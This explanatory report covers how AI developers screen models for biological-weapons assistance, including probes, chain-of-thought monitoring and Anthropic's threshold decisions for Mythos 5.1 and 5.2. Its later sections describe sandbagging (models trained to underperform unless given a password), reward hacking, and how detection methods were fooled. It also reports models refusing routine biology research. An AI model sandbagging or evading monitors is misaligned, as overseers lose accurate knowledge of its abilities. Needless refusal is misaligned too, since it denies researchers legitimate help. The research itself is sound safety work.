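# Reading AI models' reasoning to screen for biological weapons assistance and other dangerous capabilities

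## What is screened, and what can be read of a model's reasoning

A small share of what large language models can answer would help someone make a weapon. Before release, the companies that build the most capable models test what a model could help with, which is called capability assessment. Once people are using the model, the companies check conversations for dangerous requests and answers, which is called misuse screening. Developers and outside testers now examine how a model reaches its reply as well as the reply itself, using either the reasoning that many models write out as text or the numbers a model computes internally. How much this adds matters most for biological weapons, where one missed case could do enormous harm.

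### Two tasks

Developers set capability thresholds in advance, specifying which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, according to a 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers check whether a new model has that ability, and the developer uses the results to help decide what to do next.

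The tests range from quizzes to experiments with people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology, and longer tasks in which the model writes a full laboratory protocol. Other studies measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such study in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

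Testers want a version without safeguards because refusals hide what a model can do. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, combines several tests into one capability score. Its *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family simply because developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. A low score alone therefore does not show whether a model lacks the knowledge or refused to answer.

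A recent test shows why the two tasks need separate measurements. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers received several variants of the same OpenAI model: one with the surrounding biological classifiers switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and others with the full set that customers would get. On one set of requests that the model should refuse, the full versions refused every time, so testing them alone would not have revealed that an early variant without the surrounding classifiers rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set.

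Misuse screening includes automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, classifiers trained for the purpose, tracking of a user's behaviour over time, and identity checks before a user gets sensitive capabilities, according to a July 2025 taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's screens, for instance, monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Capability assessment is done under very different conditions. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra and chose its own questions, whereas a real-time screen has only moments to work on questions chosen by strangers.

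### Why biology comes first

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its early focus on biology. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. Material obstacles have also shrunk, since synthetic DNA has become cheaper and laboratory kits more standard. Many people still lack the necessary knowledge, and a language model can help them overcome that obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology protocols. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

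That is a precaution, and the evidence behind it is mixed. Some experts think the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials, and of carrying out the procedures, would still stop most novices. Anthropic describes the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and says its staff disagree about the size of the risk. Its 2024 laboratory pilot, with only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, found no uplift. A larger 2025 trial also failed to show that models made novices better in the laboratory, but Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Newer models gave correct advice more often, so the trial offers little reassurance about models released since. On present evidence, biology ranks first because of how bad the worst outcome would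 be, and that ranking doesn't depend on showing that a model has already caused such an outcome.

Biology is also a clear case of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum points out that knowledge of pathogens lets a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more harmful. A developer who removed that knowledge to prevent misuse would also make the model less useful for vaccine work.

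### The conversation, the written reasoning and the activations

A screener can read a model's conversation, its written reasoning and its activations. The conversation consists of the request, the answer and, where the model acts as an agent, the actions it takes with tools such as a web browser. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each piece of text.

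AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Much of this monitoring has relied on written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), monitoring actions or activations might be enough, but the company has so far also relied on the chain of thought. The chain of thought is convenient to monitor because a person or another model can read it without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several laboratories, recommends the method while accepting that it misses some misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that UK measurements of how far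 written reasoning can be relied on have since found weakening in several of the properties that monitoring depends on.

A model's activations are long lists of numbers. Each layer of its network produces one list for every word or word fragment, and in the small open model Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody can read these lists by eye, so a screener needs a tool, and it helps to begin with one that works on ordinary text.

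A text classifier sorts writing into classes, here harmful and harmless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built a simple one. It turns each prompt into a list of word counts, with rare words counting for more. It learns one weight per word from labelled examples, then adds up the weighted counts to give the prompt a score for "unsafe". Developers' text classifiers are usually language models trained or instructed to estimate the probability that a passage contains harmful material. These take account of context and phrasing, but they require running a second model alongside the first.

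A probe uses the same arithmetic as the word counter, with activations in place of word counts. Researchers collect a few hundred examples with labels, run them through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit the weights. For a new prompt with activations *x*, the score is

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* is the list of learned weights and *b* a fixed offset. If *s* exceeds a chosen threshold, the screen raises a flag. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it a given prompt lies. The cost is tiny because the model has computed *x* anyway, an economy that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) exploits for Anthropic's classifiers that read activations.

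An interpretable feature is also a direction, but people decide what it means after training rather than beforehand, as they do with a probe. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations by adding up a few of them. A person then examines the passages in which a given direction is most active and gives it a label, such as "infectious disease", though the label may be wrong. A screener can monitor that direction in new text.

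Probes have a corresponding weakness, because training finds whatever separates the examples, which may be something more superficial than harm. Tsatsos tested for this on prompts in which the same alarming words occur in harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) and killing a person. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so they did pick up more than vocabulary. On a separate collection, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. These were small open models and the prompts covered harm in general, so the figures do not carry over to a developer's biology screen, though such a screen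 might also react to prompts that only sound dangerous.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that a screen detects harm may mean that the text contains dangerous material, that the model understands or intends something dangerous, or that the user does.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) explains why the text of a request is not enough to determine whether the request is harmful. Harmfulness is a function *H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*) of the request's text *T*, the intent behind it *I*, and its context *C*, which includes the person's role and authorisation. A probe has access only to *T* and whatever *T* reveals about *I* and *C*.

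Schwarz tested probes on five open models. Probes trained on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests separated fresh examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, the AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At thresholds carried over from the broad data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Alternative probes blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore did contain information about which action the user was requesting, but broad training had not taught the probes to use it.

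Training cannot teach a model to know the user's purpose, though. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker send exactly the same conversation, the model computes the same activations for both, and its written reasoning draws on the same information. The reasoning may include a shrewd guess about who is asking, but that guess is based only on the text. Telling the two people apart requires outside information, such as a verified identity or a record of the user's other conversations.

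A model's reasoning bears most directly on what the model understands or intends. In an example from outside biology, the interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and trained probes to detect it (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). Much of the research on reading models' reasoning likewise aims to catch a model that is itself misbehaving. Biological misuse is usually different. If a model believes a user's false cover story and helps in good faith, it has no bad intention to detect.

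The model's intention matters more in capability assessment, because a dangerous model could look safe by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability on a test. AISI confirmed in its trends report that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, but it had found no case of a model sandbagging unprompted during its tests. A model's written reasoning or activations might show whether it lacked the answer, declined to give it, or knew it and gave another, which the score alone does not show.

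The most promising basis for misuse screening is the model's own understanding of a request. If a model has worked out what a technical request is for, its text or activations may reflect the danger even when no single word in the conversation would trigger a filter. Its reasoning then helps screeners judge the content of the conversation.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) rely less on judging users' intent and instead train models on the safety of their answers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, they observe that a model trained to refuse bad intent can be misled by a request whose purpose is unclear, and that intent can be subjective. In their method, each answer gets a reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. An answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, while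 a general answer that stops short of usable detail can still score well. In tests on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, this training improved safety, particularly on dual-use requests. However, it requires a person or a model to judge how much detail is too much.

### Why biology is hard to check

Biology offers few of the direct checks available in some other fields. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and a programmer can test code by running it. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, a model that breaks into a practice system retrieves a short string of text, so testers can confirm that it succeeded by checking for the string.

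Few people are qualified to judge models' answers to biology questions. AISI put its questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, and they averaged 38%. The best models now beat that expert baseline by up to 60%, so it is unclear who should mark their answers. For its protocol tasks, AISI uses other models to mark answers on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. It then has selected protocols tested in a laboratory, and it says that checking the quality of automated markers remains a significant part of its work.

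The laboratory step is slow, but nothing fully replaces it, because a protocol can read well and still fail at the bench. The results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says ordinary laboratory work involves "failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations". SecureBio contrasts biology with hacking, where a model can act directly on digital systems. Biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and carry out the work, so SecureBio expects dangerous ability to emerge along a spectrum, without a single clear threshold. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews how far scores on existing tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

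Nobody should run the most informative experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a study of AI help with weapons development could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers often test similar but harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to argue that success at these predicts success at the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 *Issue Brief* on reporting such tests warns that the reports may draw attention to what is possible and so increase the risk the tests are meant to measure. AISI sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, so outsiders must take a good deal on trust.

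Screening is also difficult because legitimate research can resemble its misuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software and found that models refused a significant share of routine research tasks and also failed to recognise many concealed threats. It explains this by saying that refusals follow the wording of a request more closely than the underlying biology. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis that its predecessor and four open models all answered. One refusal proves little, but it shows how a false alarm can deny help to a legitimate researcher. Missed threats are harder to illustrate from public material, although the five biology research cases that Anthropic stopped in 2026 show how difficult it is to distinguish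 research from misuse even with the full conversation available.

### What rarity does to a good screen

Two numbers describe how well a screen works: recall, the share of dangerous cases it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. The chance that a particular flag is right also depends on how common dangerous cases are.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges with a model are dangerous. A screen with a recall of 95% catches 95 of them and misses 5. Its false-positive rate is 0.05%, or one in every 2,000 harmless exchanges, so it also flags about 500 of the other 999,900. Reviewers then have about 595 flagged exchanges to read, of which roughly one in six is dangerous. If dangerous exchanges were ten times rarer and the screen's error rates stayed the same, only about one flagged exchange in 54 would be dangerous.

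| Per 1,000,000 exchanges | 100 dangerous | 10 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exchanges caught, on average | 95 | 9.5 |
| Dangerous exchanges missed, on average | 5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 500 | about 500 |
| Total flags | about 595 | about 510 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 1.9% |

The reviewers' workload hardly changes, but only about one flag in 54 is now correct. Better recall would barely help, since even perfect recall would add only half a true flag on average. The developer would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.005%, to get back to one correct flag in six.

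The average false alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. If all 500 false alarms in the example came from 10,000 exchanges with working biologists, the screen would wrongly flag about 5% of their harmless exchanges, though its overall false alarm rate would still be 0.05%.

When dangerous exchanges are rare, most flags are false alarms, and a second check on the flagged exchanges can remove many of them. This check can be slow, and could be done by a human expert or a model that reasons about the whole conversation. Suppose it dismisses nine in ten false alarms and keeps every correct flag. If 100 of a million exchanges are dangerous, 145 flags remain and about two thirds are correct. If only 10 are dangerous, about 60 flags remain and 16% are correct, the same share as the first screen alone achieves with 100 dangerous exchanges.

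## Deciding whether a model crosses a biology threshold: Claude Mythos 5.2

A developer can estimate a misuse screen's error rate by running it on thousands of exchanges, but a capability assessment ends in one decision per model, so there is no comparable way to count mistakes. Anthropic faced such a decision in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

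Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results and safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that the same methods would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

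### The two thresholds

Both thresholds come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company tests its models for catastrophic risks and publishes the results. Anthropic gives the current definitions in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model that Mythos 5.2 replaced. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers known types of weapon. A model meets it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

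The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic regards a shortage of experts as the main barrier to developing one. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace those experts, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic revised this part of its policy during 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February describes the danger as moderately resourced groups making novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the policy. The current definition depends on whether a model can replace a person, which experts can form a view on but no test score can settle.

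Anthropic handles doubt differently at the two thresholds. It finds it hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, so it treats its capable models as if they do and gives them the matching protections, including real-time classifiers, a bug bounty and security against model theft. It rates the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible, having called it "very low" in February. When in doubt about CB-2, it has so far formally labeled its models as not crossing the threshold.

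That doubt has grown since February, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help even a well-resourced group to produce a novel weapon. By June, Anthropic still placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and, in September, Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

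Starting with Mythos 5, Anthropic has restricted access to dual-use research biology in its strongest models, although it has not judged any of them to have crossed CB-2. A forum post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, proposes making such steps official by adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks. Outsiders would then at least know what sort of progress leads to which restriction.

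### What the automated tests can settle

The card for Mythos 5.1 contains four main kinds of evidence on biology.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who or what judges | Examination of reasoning or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on known weapons | Knowledge and planning in virology | Fixed scoring criteria | None reported |
| Automated tests on new designs | Skill at predicting and designing biological sequences | Scores based on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company | A comparison of how two models reasoned, on one test |
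| Expert red-teaming | How much the model adds to an expert's work, and whether the resulting plan is feasible | The experts who used the model | None reported |
| Team exercise | Whether generalists with a model can match specialists | Independent experts | None reported |

Mythos 5.1 did well on most of the automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. A third test gave a mixed result. Anthropic intends to drop that test because it doubts that the scores are much help in predicting whether a design would work.

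The tests on new designs are more demanding. Dyno had already given one of them to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 attempted it eight times. Its design scores beat Anthropic's first mark, the 75th percentile of the human participants, and its prediction scores beat the 90th. One prediction attempt beat the best human. Anthropic calls this kind of skill a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to design new sequences.

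A low score on such a test would therefore be reassuring, provided the model had tried, but a high score doesn't mean the model has crossed CB-2. The models now score high, so the automated tests can do little to settle the question. Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient for models of this class, and also uses reports from people who have worked with the model.

On one of Dyno's tests, evaluators did look at how the models had reasoned. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than the older Opus 5 under two of five conditions. The evaluators found that both models had reached similar conclusions about the data by different routes, and that both had shown good scientific judgement when the training data could have misled them. Anthropic therefore did not treat the lower scores as a decline in dangerous capability.

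Anthropic mentions no probes or interpretable features in its account of these biology tests. Judging by the headings in Mowshowitz's review, the Mythos 5.2 card does include white-box work, meaning work on a model's internals, and a test of how far the model can control its chain of thought. But both are in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model itself misbehaves.

In the biology red-teaming and the team exercise, people generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some scientific weaknesses were worse in it than in the released model. Anthropic thinks neither problem changes the conclusion, but they make it modestly less confident. The model's written reasoning might also help testers tell real ignorance from a leftover habit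 of refusing or, in principle, from sandbagging.

### Experts as judges

The case that Mythos 5.1 remained below CB-2 rests mostly on the opinions of people who used it. In the red-teaming, specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence developed a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rated the result themselves. An uplift score of 1 means that the model is comparable to a junior specialist, 2 that it saves an expert meaningful time, and 3 that it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Only a 4 means that it offers rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide, and a model would have to replace such an expert to cross CB-2. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

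The chemistry ratings show how much the results depend on which experts are chosen. Two of the three experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, which means no useful information beyond textbooks and a simple web search. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's decision based on the public evidence but objects that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Replacing one or two people on a panel that small could change the median.

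The team exercise came closer to testing the threshold directly. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a solution to a defensive research problem. Two of the teams included specialists in the relevant field and three had only generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise. This complicates the decision because the threshold is about replacing experts, although five teams are very few and a doctorate in a field is far from enough to make someone a leader in it.

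Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because of the kinds of mistakes it made. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones. It accepted whatever framing the user supplied and offered optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The best argument for Anthropic's decision is that using the model well still required much of the expertise it was supposed to replace. That argument rests on what people saw in the model's answers. Activations or written reasoning might help show whether the model had any internal sign that it was guessing.

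For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz quotes results from a similar exercise with two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But graders have not given any report to date more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of specialists.

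Anthropic describes the remaining failures of judgement as "subtle yet pervasive". For example, Mythos 5.2 cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing research. The teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which the model didn't necessarily cause. The model might have scored higher with better tools, so the exercise doesn't establish the upper limit of its abilities.

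Outside organisations can check a developer's judgement, but they have not examined every risk equally. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release for its ability to do AI research, under an unpaid agreement limited to that subject. The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision criticises Anthropic for disclosing no third-party assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks. OpenAI still makes the final decision about its own model, but outsiders have published biological findings to compare that decision with.

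### A trial with 153 novices

Participants who say they could not have done a task without a model are guessing, because nobody observed them trying it without one. A randomised trial replaces this guess with results from a comparison group that works without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory.

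The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to a group with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only internet access. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no protocols. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

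The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). On individual tasks, the group with models often did somewhat better. In cell culture, the growing of living cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and the group as a whole was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

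Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw without models, doubling the odds of success would have meant nine or ten finishers in the group with models, and a trial of this size would have detected that only about 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. The result is evidence against a very large benefit for novices from mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about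 a moderate one.

The trial is weaker evidence about later models. Many participants struggled because the models gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices would have had difficulty noticing these errors. Newer models built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, according to Hong and colleagues. This obstacle may therefore be smaller now. Other obstacles may remain. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models, and their trial did not cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory.

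The trial is also relevant to only one of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, which is about people with basic technical training. Most participants had roughly that level of training. CB-2 is about well-resourced teams that lack one rare specialist, so a trial with undergraduates doesn't address it. Testing for CB-2 would need teams of experienced scientists, a control group and a harmless problem as hard as the dangerous one. The exercise with Mythos 5.2 had experienced participants but relied on estimates of what they could have done without the model.

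Such estimates can be unreliable because people easily misjudge what a model adds to laboratory work. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the participants with models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. During the trial, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Neither finding shows that the experts who graded Mythos 5.2 were wrong.

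### Whether the tests would catch a jump

Mowshowitz doubts that Mythos 5.2 crosses the CB-2 threshold, but objects to how Anthropic decides: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered CB-2. If each model is only a little better than the last, no single release will look like the one that matters, and at some point somebody will find a way around the failures that now limit the models. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the current tests would show this in advance.

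The worry is well founded, because the case for placing the model below CB-2 rests on its weaknesses, some of which depend on how people use it. Anthropic found with Mythos 5.1 that better prompting and supporting software reduced the weaknesses somewhat, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Anthropic's testers can measure a model only with the techniques they know at the time, and someone could find a clever workaround months after release, when the formal assessment is over.

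The tests may also give the models too few resources. In one of the Dyno tests, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommends publishing how scores change with a larger budget. If scores were still rising steeply at the limit, that would be a warning sign, and a single score would not show it. According to the same review, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

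Anthropic's closest thing to an answer is in the Mythos 5.1 card, which predates Mowshowitz's post. There the company concedes that short, bounded tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, and that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most out of a model. It therefore weighs experts' reports alongside the scores and restricts dual-use biology before a model crosses CB-2.

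Relying on experts does not answer the objection, because they have to find the workaround themselves during a short exercise. Early restrictions are a better response, because they limit the damage if Anthropic does not notice in time that a model has crossed the threshold. But they offer the least protection when Anthropic approves organisations to use Mythos 5.2. These organisations use the same underlying model with more permissive biology safeguards, so a mistaken capability assessment would matter most for them.

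## Models that answer wrongly on purpose: two experiments

Anthropic judged its latest models to be below the CB-2 threshold largely because of the mistakes they made. But a mistake only shows a limit if the model was trying to answer correctly. A model that gets a virology question wrong may be sandbagging, which means hiding what it knows from its testers.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might want to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. A malicious developer might train it to fool the testers. Or a developer might cause the problem by accident, for instance by training a model to stop refusing dangerous questions, so that it answers them all but some of them badly.

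Sandbagging is hard to prove because it is a gap between a model's score and its true ability, which may be unknown. *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that feign good behaviour, avoids this problem by comparing a model's scores on harmless questions with and without a note that presents them as part of a dangerous-capability test. If the score drops when the note is there, the model could have done better. Another approach is to build a sandbagging model, so that its true ability is known, and then test whether anyone can detect the sandbagging.

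### The auditing game

The UK's AISI took this second approach with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A red team of three or four people prepared five open models. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team trained them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To show that the ability was still there, a sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises.

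The other three models were benign, but the red team tried to make them look guilty. Baobab overused double negatives. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. For Yew, the red team copied a small model that the blue team already had for comparison and added layers that did nothing.

The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hacking, noughts and crosses, and difficult science questions, some of them in biology. In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' outputs and activations, and it judged only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It rated each of the three benign models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and it was most suspicious of Yew, the padded copy of a model it knew to be honest. It gave Cedar, which was sandbagging, a 25% chance of doing so and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed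 is Cedar".

In the second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It now caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it wrongly stopped suspecting Oak. It finished with two of the five models classified correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. The team probably overstated its confidence, since it could win on a sandbagger only by reporting at least 90% confidence that the model was sandbagging. In an earlier practice game against simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign model, so much of the difficulty came from the red team's efforts.

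Taylor and colleagues studied ten methods. They tried three of them (sparse autoencoders, added noise and probes trained specifically on sandbagging) only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Result on the sandbaggers | False alarms and other problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | | |
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar, raised some suspicion of Oak | Many benign models looked suspicious |
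| Trying different prompts | Missed Cedar, raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points | Benign models' scores rose too |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation | Incriminated neither | Results varied between benign models |
| **Inside the model** | | |
| Probes for deception | Detected Cedar, missed Oak | Double negatives set them off |
| Probes for sandbagging | Detected Cedar on some tests, missed Oak | No clear gain over deception probes |
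| Adding noise to the model's weights | Slightly larger gains where a model was sandbagging | Scores also rose where it was not |
| Sparse autoencoders | Found features for errors, hedging and refusal | The original, honest model also had a suspicious feature |
| **Further training** | | |
| On one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both | Some benign models also improved |
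| On an answer from a different test | Helped with Cedar, not Oak | The honest reference model also improved |
| On complying with harmful requests | Helped with neither | Scores mostly fell |

Reading outputs misled the blue team most. An AI agent that compared transcripts noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science questions, and took this as a sign that the model was aiming for 50%. The team also tried prompts that should not raise a benign model's score, including Bible verses, but found that unrelated text could do so. It never found a principled way to tell which improvements were suspicious.

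The probes did better than anything else in the first round. To train them, the blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, and recorded the activations. The probe gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, more consistently than it did for any other model. Once the password was available, the researchers found that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. This was true even after they allowed for whether each answer was correct, so the probe had detected more than wrong answers.

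The blue team did not know that at the time and gave the probe little weight. This was a serious but understandable mistake. Double negatives were setting off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and the team had no clean way to correct for it. The readings on Oak were useless. Maple also looked deceptive because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set. A developer relying on such a probe would also have to decide what counts as a normal reading for a model it does not yet trust.

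Sparse autoencoders had a similar weakness. The red team had made both sandbaggers from the same Llama model. When that original model took the tests, its most active feature was labelled as explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request, even though the model had not refused anything. A blue team that saw this could easily have accused an honest model of sandbagging.

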